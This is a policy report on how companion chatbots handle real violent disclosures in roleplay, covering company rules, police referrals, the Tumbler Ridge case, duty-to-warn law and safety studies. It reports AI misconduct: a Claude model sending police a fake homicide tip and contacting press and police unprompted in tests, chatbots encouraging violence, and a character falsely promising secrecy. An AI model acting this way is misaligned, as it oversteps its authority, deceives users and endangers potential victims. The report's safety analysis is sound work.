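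It also leaves out weapons. OpenAI's Model Spec lists as a serious error a reply to "I want to shoot someone" that asks whether the user already has a gun, but that reply also offers advice on getting one. Clinicians assessing danger ordinarily ask about access to weapons. A later message could ask the man to give anything he planned to use to someone else for safekeeping, without asking what it is.

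OpenAI's preferred answer to "I want to shoot someone" is milder than the longer reply above. It suggests that a user who feels angry or overwhelmed might talk to someone they trust or seek professional support. That's reasonable for one sentence with no target or date, but if the user has named a victim and said Friday, it would seem to ignore those details. However, nobody has tried the longer reply on people with violent plans.

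### Services for people afraid of harming others

Someone who fears that he will kill a colleague has fewer obvious places to turn than someone who is suicidal, for whom there are well-known crisis lines. If the danger is immediate, he can call emergency services or go to a hospital emergency department. In the United States, the 988 line takes calls about any emotional crisis, but he may not realise that it is for him because its full name mentions suicide.

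There is more specialised help for partner violence. Britain's Respect Phoneline, Australia's Men's Referral Service and A Call for Change in Massachusetts all talk to people who are abusing a partner or worry that they might. Organisations such as Life After Hate in the United States and EXIT-Deutschland in Germany help people who want to leave violent extremist movements. When the user's country and the kind of violence he is talking about are known, a model can suggest one suitable service, which is more useful than a long list.

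Some people who fear harming others are not dangerous. Obsessive-compulsive disorder can cause unwanted thoughts of stabbing a child or pushing a stranger under a train, which horrify the person who has them. *Risk assessment and management in obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Veale, Freeston and colleagues, 2009) reports no recorded cases of someone with the disorder acting on such an obsession, and warns that a heavy-handed risk assessment can make the patient worse. A companion should therefore answer "I keep picturing hurting her and I can't bear it" differently from "I'm going to hurt her on Friday". In the first case, it should gently suggest seeing a doctor or therapist who knows the disorder.

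### Whether to resume the story

If the user's answer is innocent, the companion should resume the story at once, from the line where it stopped and without a lecture. A novelist who explains that her nurse is a fictional character has given it no reason to impose a cooling-off period.

If a user has confirmed a real plan, the companion should not resume the same plot that evening. Bushman's *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002) is evidence against the argument that acting out the killing in fiction might let him discharge his anger. In the study, 600 students received an insulting comment on an essay, and some were then asked to hit a punching bag while thinking about the person responsible. Those students were angrier and more aggressive afterward than students who had sat quietly. Writing a story during a custody dispute differs from hitting a bag after an insult in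 a laboratory, but the result gives no support to rehearsing revenge on a real person.

The harder case is a user who confirms the plan and then says he was joking. If saying that were enough to resume the story, he would soon learn to say it. The companion can ask him to explain the worrying details, and refuse to resume stories about the real person even if his explanation is good. It can still offer a different story or just talk with him. If the user has a delusion, the companion would also have to leave out whatever reinforced it, which is sometimes the character itself. The companion shouldn't make that decision alone if a trained person can review the conversation.

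### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec sorts its rules by who can override them. Neither app developers nor users can override root-level rules, which include the duty to try to prevent imminent real-world harm and the bans on encouraging violence and reinforcing delusions. A companion company that builds on OpenAI's models therefore can't cancel these rules by instructing the model never to break character. The advice that a model should never change or quit a conversation about mental health is only at user level, so it is easier to override.

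OpenAI tells its models never to decide whether to refuse a request by asking what the user intends, which seems to conflict with asking about a disclosure. The rule makes sense for requests, since anyone who wants dangerous information can claim a harmless reason. But a companion's question serves a different purpose. Chail wasn't asking for anything that a refusal could have withheld, and a question would have helped the model decide whether to go on speaking as Sarai.

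On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a version of its Model Spec reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the absolute limits unchanged and the order of authority much the same. The new text has several more pages on how to use context and a user's history, which a companion needs to connect Thursday's hearing with an earlier chat. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. "I want to shoot someone" has the same weakness, as there is no story around it.

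Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets companies give Claude another name and personality, and compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same in every part. Whatever those companies instruct, Claude should refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A Claude-based companion therefore has to leave its role at least far enough to do those things.

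The companion companies' published measures deal more with self-harm than with threats to others. For self-harm, Replika briefly replaces the character's words with replies written by its staff. Character.AI announced in October 2024 that certain phrases about suicide or self-harm would bring up a notice directing the user to a crisis line. Such a notice does not make the companion break character, so the roleplay may continue in the next message as if nothing had happened.

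A new owner may soon set Character.AI's rules. The bankrupt company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no bidder would keep it running. A court approved the sale procedures on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the platform closes, all its users will lose their characters, including users who have told a character something they have told nobody else. The company should plan for a closure as carefully as for breaking character in a single conversation.

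### Characters written to urge violence

Some character cards have a violent premise. The analysis company Graphika searched five large character platforms in January 2025 and found characters based on real mass shooters, Nazis and other extremists on all of them. Graphika's *Character Flaws* reports that no platform had more than 50 such characters, out of tens or hundreds of thousands. Keyword searches miss disguised names, so the true numbers were probably higher, but they would still be a small share.

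Most of the mass shooter characters seemed to exist for erotic roleplay, with the killings as backstory. The characters based on historical figures such as Hitler were more likely to repeat the ideology. Futurism found a similar mixture on Character.AI, where one character based on a school attacker was described as "caring, sweet and violent". Character.AI's terms prohibit content that promotes terrorism or violent extremism. When Futurism first asked about these characters in December 2024, the company deleted only the ones mentioned in Futurism's email. More than a year later, simple searches still turned up others with the killers' real names and photographs, including 24 on one account.

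Choosing such a character is weak evidence of violent intent, since so many of these users are fans of true crime or dark romance. But after a disclosure, the model can hardly dissuade the user in character when the character is a celebrated murderer, who would have to abandon his whole personality to plead for someone's life. His approval could also mean more than a stranger's to a user who identifies with him. Both points favour leaving the story earlier. If the intent is real, continuing the roleplay does more harm with such a character, so *B* rises and the threshold in the formula falls.

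Platforms can allow ordinary fictional villains. A character card can have a mafia boss threaten rivals and be as cruel as the plot needs, provided the card doesn't control how the companion responds once a user discloses a real plan. But a card that presses the user to attack real people is no longer fiction, and the platform should remove it rather than rely on the companion to break character in time. Voinea and colleagues argue that AI companies share moral responsibility for such harm even though they can't fully control what a chatbot generates, because they can monitor its use and change it after release.

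Users can also write their own character cards. A user might create a companion whose only instruction is to keep him from losing his nerve about Dean. Because the user wrote this about a real man, the model should read the card as a possible disclosure of violent intent, even though it was written before the first message.

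## Referral to human reviewers and the police

If a user says he plans to attack his former flatmate on Friday, a companion can break character and ask him to stay away, but it can't check whether he does. Somebody has to pass the disclosure on to people who can visit him, warn the flatmate or find out whether he owns a gun. Giving him a helpline number is also a referral, but it lets him decide whether to seek help. A report to the police takes that decision away from him, often without his knowledge, so the company needs stronger evidence and clearer rules before making one.

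### From an automatic flag to the police

OpenAI has published one of the fuller accounts of this process. Its software uses classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists to scan conversations, and trained staff read what it flags. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to a more detailed investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria.

| Step | Who decides | What they can go on | What can follow |
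|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | Software, at a threshold the company sets | Messages, and sometimes patterns across chats | Nothing, or a human review |
| Human review | Trained reviewers | The flagged chat, what surrounds it and past behaviour | Dismissal, a ban or an investigation |
| Account action | The company | The reviewers' findings | A ban, which the user can appeal |
| Investigation | Specialist staff, with mental health experts in difficult cases | Additional context | No further action, or a police report |
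| Police response | The police | The report, plus their own records | A visit, a referral to health services, an arrest or nothing |

The threshold for the automatic flag matters a great deal because nobody reviews a chat that the software does not flag. OpenAI is also automating part of how it acts against accounts. On 30 October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account after several such chats (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). That is reasonable only if a person also reads the chats that the software ends, because otherwise nobody learns why the user was fixated.

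OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. Without the outcomes, readers can't tell how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI has promised a first safety report in early 2027.

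### What the model itself can do

In an ordinary chat, the model can only write replies, so it can urge the user to call someone but can't make the call itself. It also usually can't detect whether a separate classifier has flagged the conversation.

The companion still affects what happens next, because the reviewer reads its questions and the user's answers. Suppose the companion, playing a squire, asks the user, playing a knight, whether he really has a hearing on Thursday, and the user says yes and names his ex-wife's partner. The reviewer then has a fact about the real world instead of a violent story. An innocent answer is just as useful, since it may let the reviewer close the case in a minute.

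A company could also let the model flag a chat for human review, which seems worthwhile in roleplay because the model may have weeks of plot to go on while the classifier has only the latest messages. Letting the model contact the police directly is a much worse idea. In October 2026, Anthropic and the Philadelphia police confirmed that a Claude model had posed as someone with information about an unsolved killing and sent the police a bogus tip (Viviani, 2026, *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*). Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes similar behaviour in tests, where the model wrote to the press and the police about apparent wrongdoing when it was given the means to send email and told to take initiative. Anthropic's constitution now tells Claude to basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing. A roleplay model could also report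 a murder that happened only in a story.

### Companion apps compared with general assistants

Replika's and Character.AI's privacy policies contain the usual clause that lets a company share data to protect someone's safety, so both companies could report a threat. But they have said much less than OpenAI about who would read a threat to another person, how soon, and what would lead them to report it to the police.

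Reviewers for roleplay companion apps would also have a harder job, because violent roleplay is so common there. They can't judge a flagged message without seeing the character card and the earlier plot.

Many smaller companion apps rent their model from another company, which makes it less clear who is responsible for handling threats. The supplier may scan messages for abuse but typically knows only which app sent them, not which user. The app's developer can identify the user but may have no reviewers. Unless their contract says who handles threats, each company may assume the other does. If someone runs a model on their own computer, no company sees the conversation.

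### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company's software had flagged the account and reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They chose only the ban because they did not identify "credible and imminent planning", according to the letter. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to ministers by two McGill University researchers, Owen and Hayes (2026), reports that the software had flagged the conversations several times and that employees had debated telling the Canadian police.

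The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

The reviewers may have applied the rule correctly, since the attack was about eight months away and possibly nothing was imminent in June. But imminence helps to decide whether to send a patrol car tonight, and is little help in deciding whether anyone should monitor the person at all. Chail also had his plan for most of a year. Canadian law already takes a broader view in a related area. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), which concerned a psychiatrist who wanted to disclose a man's plan to kill, the Supreme Court of Canada treated imminence as a matter of urgency and did not always require a time limit.

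O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it found it today. She dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the attack. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because, if the new criteria were in force before February, OpenAI could have used them to review cases it had not referred under the old ones. Solomon later said the company would review those cases, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Any company that lowers its referral threshold should routinely review its earlier cases.

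A referral might not have prevented the attack. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said afterwards that officers had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns that they later returned. The police didn't have the conversations OpenAI had, OpenAI didn't know everything the police knew, and evidently neither had enough to act decisively. Sharing the information might have changed that, though the police had already had several chances to intervene.

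BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that Canadian ministers left their first meeting with OpenAI disappointed, and that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation. Fraser told The Logic that there were problems with how the company assessed the credibility and imminence of threats. OpenAI then promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April.

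British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 21 September. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). She also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Outsiders can judge OpenAI's rule, but they can't judge how well its reviewers applied it until the chats are released.

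### Anthropic's reports in Florida, San Francisco and South Korea

Anthropic, by contrast, has been criticised for reporting people who say they meant nothing by their messages. A 30-year-old Florida woman allegedly told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026 that she was going to shoot up the county sheriff's office, and about 20 hours later that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as described in Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them because they were so severe, and the company told law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and she later said she used AI like a "diary".

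The referral seems justified on the evidence in the arrest report. She had named a real place and said she had obtained a weapon, and neither statement was part of a story. The diary remark explains why she might not have expected anyone to read what she wrote, but people also write real plans in diaries.

Prosecutors charged a Florida woman with making a written threat over a conversation with Claude, a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*. The Florida statute requires that the sender transmit the threat in a way that lets another person view it, and prosecutors can argue that Anthropic's reviewers could view it. But in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the US Supreme Court held that a conviction for threats requires at least recklessness, meaning the speaker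 consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat. Somebody who sincerely believed that nobody would read the words therefore has a plausible defence.

The San Francisco report came first, in August. The man who said he had been joking about killing Anthropic's chief executive had also claimed to have bought a rifle. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) cites the San Francisco Standard, which obtained the police report. According to the Standard, he wrote the messages on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic contacted the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned him. Anthropic acted far too slowly if a reviewer read the messages on the Friday, but the problem was the review queue if nobody read them until after the weekend.

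A third report led police in South Korea to visit a man's home. On 24 November the man, who was in his 40s and annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. According to *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026), Anthropic immediately told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help, and they traced him through his IP address. Officers arrived on 2 December with a tactical unit on standby, found no explosives and ended the investigation at the scene. The man said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) called the visit a raid. The Korean police were still considering whether the law on threats covers a chatbot conversation that nobody had posted publicly.

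Eight days passed between his message and the visit, so a quick report doesn't guarantee a quick response abroad. In two of the three cases, the user had threatened Anthropic. That may only reflect which cases reach the press, and threats against AI companies can be real. But a company that is both the reviewer and the possible victim may take a threat to its own staff more seriously than a threat to someone like Dean. Brinsa complains, fairly, that Anthropic hasn't published a threshold. Publishing one would help others check whether it treats both kinds of threat alike.

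### What US law allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents of those messages. As an exception, a company may give a government body messages relating to an emergency if the company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay.

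This exception permits a report but doesn't require one. It also covers only American federal, state and local bodies, which may be one reason Anthropic went through the FBI in the Korean case. It concerns physical danger, whereas Anthropic's privacy policy, as Constantin quotes it, also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. To disclose messages for that reason, Anthropic would need a different exception, such as the user's consent. Courts haven't settled whether the Act covers chatbots. A chatbot company might count as the recipient of the user's messages, in which case it could share them, just as anyone can share a letter they receive.

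Police can also ask for data in an emergency. OpenAI received ten such requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026 it received 28, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

US law does require providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. A similar duty for violent threats would probably produce many useless reports, because a violent sentence is usually not a crime and its meaning depends on the rest of the conversation. Possessing an abuse image, by contrast, is itself a crime, and software can match known images.

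### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. The best-known version of the duty comes from two California Supreme Court decisions about a psychologist.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further steps to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

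In 1974 the court held that therapists could have a duty to warn the intended victim. After rehearing the case, it replaced that duty with a broader one in 1976. A therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, or who should have done so by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the victim. Depending on the case, this can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The psychologist had told the police, but Tarasoff was still killed. A company that adopted this duty therefore could not assume that a police report would always fulfill it.

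California has since narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a boy from custody after he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, and he did so. The court found no duty to warn because he had threatened no identifiable victim. A later statute makes therapists liable only if the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The rule would therefore be hard to apply to a school attack unless the attacker had named somebody.

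The analogy with a therapist is imperfect because no single party at OpenAI combines a therapist's years of training, face-to-face contact with the patient, licence and legal liability. OpenAI's reviewers are trained in the company's policies and read a stranger's messages. The language model has had the long conversation with the user, but it has no licence and can't be sued.

The relationship is a closer match, at least for companion apps. The court imposed the duty because a therapist and patient have what the law calls a special relationship. Companion companies sell a relationship with a character, and users may tell that character more than they would tell a therapist. It is harder to say that a general assistant has a special relationship with someone who uses it for shopping lists, although Gavalas allegedly used one for shopping at first.

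Confidentiality is less of an obstacle to reporting for chatbot companies than for therapists. Therapists promise it, so the court had to decide when public safety outweighs it. Chatbot companies say in their terms that they may report users, though many users haven't read them.

The largest difference between a therapist and a companion app is scale. A therapist might have a few dozen patients and hear one serious threat in a year. An app with a million users could flag about a thousand people, nearly all of them harmless. A duty to act on everything the software *should* have detected would push the company to report in bulk, while a duty limited to what reviewers know would tempt it to employ fewer of them.

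The most defensible version of the duty would combine two narrower ones. The first would require a company to have a reasonable review system, so it couldn't avoid responsibility by choosing not to look. The second would require it to take reasonable steps once a human reviewer has concluded that a threat to someone is serious. Under the second duty, the outcome in the Tumbler Ridge case would depend on what the reviewers concluded in June 2025, which is one reason the missing chats and internal messages matter.

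### Companion laws cover self-harm

California and New York both passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. California's SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol against producing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and to make a similar referral. Both laws also require operators to tell users in certain circumstances that they are not talking to a person.

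Neither law's protocol covers harm to others. If a user tells his companion that he will kill Dean on Friday, neither protocol applies. If he adds that he wants to die, the operator must refer him to a crisis service, but the laws don't require anyone to respond to the threat against Dean. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but those figures won't include threats to other people.

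An earlier New York bill, Assembly Bill 6767, would also have required protocols for possible physical harm to others. Adding that requirement to both laws would be a modest change. Companies would have to decide in advance how their software, characters and staff respond to a threat, but they would not have to report every threat to the police.

### Lives saved against false reports

Referral is easiest to justify in individual cases. An alert on 17 December 2021 would have given the police eight days to find Chail, who had a crossbow. OpenAI's report to the FBI about a user who was threatening his former girlfriend ended in a criminal sentence. Research on mass shooters tentatively suggests that people who leak their plans are sometimes crying for help. If so, not reporting a threat also fails the person who made it.

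However, a police visit can seriously harm someone who was only writing. In 2017 a police officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch, who was unarmed, after a hoax caller sent police to his home. A malicious person could try the same thing by typing threats into someone else's account. A false report can also do lasting damage without violence. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022 that Google had flagged a father for photographs he took of his small son for a doctor. A Google reviewer looked at the material before the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

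Courts can also mistake fantasy for a plan. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, described kidnapping, killing and eating real women he knew, including his wife, in chats on a fetish website. A jury convicted him in 2013 of conspiracy to kidnap. The trial judge threw out the verdict the next year, after Valle had spent about 21 months in custody, and an appeals court agreed in 2015 that the evidence fitted fantasy roleplay at least as well as a real plot. The dates he set for the kidnappings had passed without anything happening. The chats contained real names and dates, which are among the signs of a real disclosure. Those signs justified an investigation, but the jury relied on them too heavily.

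Users who hear about cases like these may stop confiding. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of threats increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is one statistical study, and homicide rates change for many reasons, but if the estimate is even roughly right, a reporting rule can lead to more deaths. A chatbot user can also leave more easily than a patient, by switching to an app that doesn't review conversations.

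These objections are stronger against police reports than against human review. Review does less harm to an innocent user, so it needs less evidence under the threshold formula. It still needs strict rules about who can see a chat and for how long.

Some cases fall between the two, where the threat is credible but nothing suggests it is imminent, and companies have few places to refer them. Britain has one for threats to public figures. The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, set up in 2006, puts police officers and mental health staff in the same unit. In a study of 100 of its cases (James and colleagues, 2010), 57 people went into hospital and community services took on 26. For someone like Chail, a referral to such a unit would have been better than one to the local police. OpenAI is moving towards smaller versions of the same idea. It already alerts parents with linked accounts when it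 deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and in April it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to notify when they may need support, though that contact should not be the person the user is threatening.

### What a character may promise

A companion playing a squire can promise, within the story, never to reveal the knight's secret. When the user confides something real, the same promise is false, because the company stores the conversation and may read it. A therapist character on Character.AI made this promise to testers.

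If a user asks whether the companion will tell anyone, it could answer:

> I can't promise that. The company that runs this app keeps our chats, and its staff may read them. If they think somebody is in danger, they may contact the police. I don't know whether anyone is reading this chat.

The last sentence is there because the model usually can't tell. The company can adjust the wording if it has no reviewers.

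An answer like this could make a dangerous user stop talking, but without it he would be confiding under a false belief, and a companion that lies about secrecy gives every other user a reason to distrust it. It would be fairer to tell people at sign-up, before they have anything to hide, in a sentence they will actually read. The drawback is that the Florida woman might then have written in a paper diary, and nobody would have checked on her.

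Whether to tell a user about a report depends mostly on timing. If the company tells him before the police have acted, he may attack sooner, hide the weapon or blame the person he threatened. A ban creates the same risks, because he will know from it that somebody has read his messages. The company should contact the police first and agree with them when to close the account.

The reasons for secrecy are much weaker afterwards. Canada's federal privacy law already requires a company that discloses personal information because of a life-threatening emergency to tell the person the information is about, in writing and without delay, although a separate provision on suspected crimes has no such requirement. A good general rule would be to tell the user once the police have contacted him or closed the case, unless they give a specific reason to wait. The notice should list the messages the company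 passed on and explain how to appeal. Someone the police have cleared could then ask the company to restore his account and delete the flag, so that the next reviewer doesn't treat it as evidence against him.

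## How companions respond to violent disclosures today

A companion replies to a disclosure before a reviewer reads it. Studies published in 2026 suggest that companions usually respond with sympathy and rarely object. But only some of these studies used real conversations. Others used invented users or direct requests for help with an attack, and several tested general assistants instead of companion apps.

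### Conversations with people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, has the best figures on how chatbots reply to people who really want to hurt someone. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers collected chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, many of whom belonged to a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a Gemini model label them using written definitions of 28 kinds of message. Two researchers then checked every user message the model had marked as violent or suicidal, and kept 82 violent and 69 suicidal messages. Their definition of a violent message excludes games, fiction and roleplay, so the 82 are close to the disclosures this report covers.

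The table shows how often the chatbot reacted in each way within the next three messages.

| Chatbot's reaction | After 82 violent messages | After 69 suicidal messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 59.6% (about 50) | 66.2% (about 47) |
| Discouraged the harm | 16.7% (about 14) | 56.4% (about 40) |
| Encouraged or helped with the harm | 33.3% (about 28) | 9.9% (about 7) |

The paper's percentages come from a formula that adjusts slightly for small samples, and the counts in brackets follow from that formula. The rows overlap because a chatbot can both acknowledge someone's anger and encourage it.

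The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence. The figure is a third of cases in the introduction and 33.3% in the chart, but 17% in the results section. The 17% is probably a mistake, because it is 14 out of 82, and 14 is the count for *discouraging* violence.

Chatbots discouraged self-harm more than three times as often as they discouraged violence. This fits what companies have published about their safeguards, which mostly concern suicide. One of the worst replies went to a user who wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, "do it with her beside you". This might have delayed him, but it accepted both the delusion and the plan.

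The labels for the chatbot's replies are much less reliable than those for the users' messages. The researchers checked ten replies that Gemini had marked as encouraging violence, and a majority of the human raters agreed with the label on only three. The raters also confirmed only three of ten labels for discouraging violence. One supposed example of discouragement asked a suicidal user to put down a knife. If the same error rate applied to the replies in the table, only about eight of the 28 encouragement labels and four of the 14 discouragement labels would be correct. The error rate in the table may be lower, since the checked replies came from the logs as a whole, where real violence was very rare.

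The sample also can't show how often chatbots encourage violence in general. The researchers kept only logs with signs of delusion from people who said they had come to harm, so people a chatbot had calmed down are probably missing. Only two of the 19 people sent more than four violent messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of messages were exchanged with GPT-4o, a general assistant that OpenAI released in 2024, and 11.8% with GPT-5.

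Still, many of these people used the assistant much as others use a companion app. All 19 expressed affection for it or romantic interest in it. One was writing a screenplay, asked the assistant to play a recurring character and fell in love with it. Another believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that its employees had to die. This person died by suicide while messaging the assistant.

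### Simulated users on Replika and Character.AI

Conversations on companion apps are private, so some researchers have a language model play the user instead. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had models draft profiles of nine people, and a clinical psychologist chose the most suitable drafts. The nine had depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, an eating disorder or an incel identity. (Incels are men who typically blame women for their own lack of sex and relationships.)

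Gemini 2.5 Flash played each person on a paid Replika account, with the companion set up as a boyfriend or girlfriend. It made small talk for about 40 exchanges to give Replika some history, then acted out nine scenarios of about 15 exchanges each. A second copy of the model scored each message before it was sent, based on how well it fitted the person and the scenario, and returned it for rewriting if the score was too low. GPT-5 then labelled each of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful or harmless.

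The paper reports that 15.2% of the replies were harmful, though its breakdown by type of user adds up to 237 replies, or 14.2%. The researchers labelled 250 exchanges by hand and found that GPT-5's labels matched theirs 86.8% of the time. If about 15% of those replies were harmful, labelling every reply harmless would have matched about 85% of the time, so this result is limited evidence that GPT-5 can identify harmful replies.

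Only one of the nine, an incel called Alex, had scenarios about violence towards other people. In the scenario where he admits to imagining revenge and asks whether he is a monster, five of Replika's 16 replies (31.2%) were harmful. All 16 came from one conversation, and even if they were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 59%. In one of the five, Replika told Alex that he seemed to have found "a sense of certainty" in his beliefs about women. This is much milder than telling a would-be assassin that his plan is wise, but Alex had also disclosed much less and had no named target or date.

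In another scenario, Alex asked for help organising other men to "make people notice us". Replika asked him what he had in mind and how the two of them could work together. Three of its 16 replies in this scenario were harmful.

Juneja and Lomidze also sorted the replies by what Replika was doing in them:

- Supporting or mirroring the user: 90.9%
- Giving a neutral or factual answer: 4.4%
- Redirecting the conversation: 3.3%
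- Refusing or setting a boundary: 1.4%

Nearly all the harmful replies were supportive. Replika rarely said anything hostile, but it responded to dangerous intentions as warmly as to a bad day at work. Alex was a partial exception, since he received 18 of the 23 replies that set a boundary. He said 12 times that he intended to do something risky or harmful. Replika set a boundary in seven of those cases and gave a harmful reply in two. It was far more compliant with users who meant to harm themselves by drinking or starving. These numbers are tiny, but Replika seems to resist open aggression better than a quiet request for support. A user who describes his plan calmly, as Chail did, may therefore meet less resistance than one who speaks angrily.

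The researchers repeated the test on Character.AI with the same nine simulated users. They chose two ordinary characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, and avoided ones with names like "Alice the Bully". Of 1,586 replies, 35.7% were harmful, more than twice the share on Replika. When a simulated user stated a risky intention and the character answered supportively, 60.3% of the answers were harmful. The researchers did not report these results by scenario, so there is no separate figure for Alex's violent fantasies.

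Some of the harm in these tests was fictional, because Juneja and Lomidze count continuing a violent roleplay scene as harm. All nine simulated users acted out a sexual roleplay in which they brought in a knife, and 48.6% of Replika's replies in that scenario were harmful, one of the highest rates in the study. A company could reasonably forbid such scenes, but playing along with a fictional knife is a different mistake, if it is a mistake at all, from encouraging a real attack. An app could lower its overall harm score by banning dark roleplay and still respond to disclosures just as badly.

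### Longer conversations and firmer plans

Threat assessors worry more when someone moves from thinking about an attack to preparing it, so a companion should become more careful at that point. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared four companion apps with four general models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using six simulated users aged 13 to 68. Each was either thinking about something dangerous or planning it, and the researchers counted red flags in the replies.

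On the companion apps, the average across the six people rose from 10.9 red flags per trial at the thinking stage to 19.2 at the planning stage. The general models' average hardly changed, from 4.8 to 5.5. The largest increase on the companion apps was for a 68-year-old widow, from 11.2 to 29.2. The companion apps did better at the planning stage only for a 26-year-old woman. These figures don't separate violence towards others from other crises, and they count mild and grave lapses equally. But a safe companion would produce fewer red flags at the planning stage than at the thinking stage.

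Companions' replies can also become less safe as a conversation gets longer. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested character models in conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, covering 13 categories of unsafe content. With GPT-4o mini, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 16.9% at one turn to 49.8% at seven. With ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, it rose from 23.2% to 51.1%. Across the ten character models, 83.6% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations had a safe first reply, and 15.9% became unsafe only at the sixth or seventh reply.

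This result shows that testing only first replies greatly understates how often users will meet an unsafe one. It doesn't prove that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, because every extra reply is another chance to fail. If each reply from GPT-4o mini had an independent 16.9% chance of being unsafe, about 73% of seven-turn conversations would contain an unsafe reply, well above the 49.8% the researchers found. Seven turns is very short for a conversation with a companion. Chail exchanged about 230 messages a day with Sarai.

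### Requests for help with an attack

In the most widely reported test, researchers asked chatbots for practical help. For *Killer Apps*, published in March 2026, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Eight were general assistants, and the other two were Replika and Character.AI. The researchers created accounts for 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They ran 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings of places of worship, and collected 720 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

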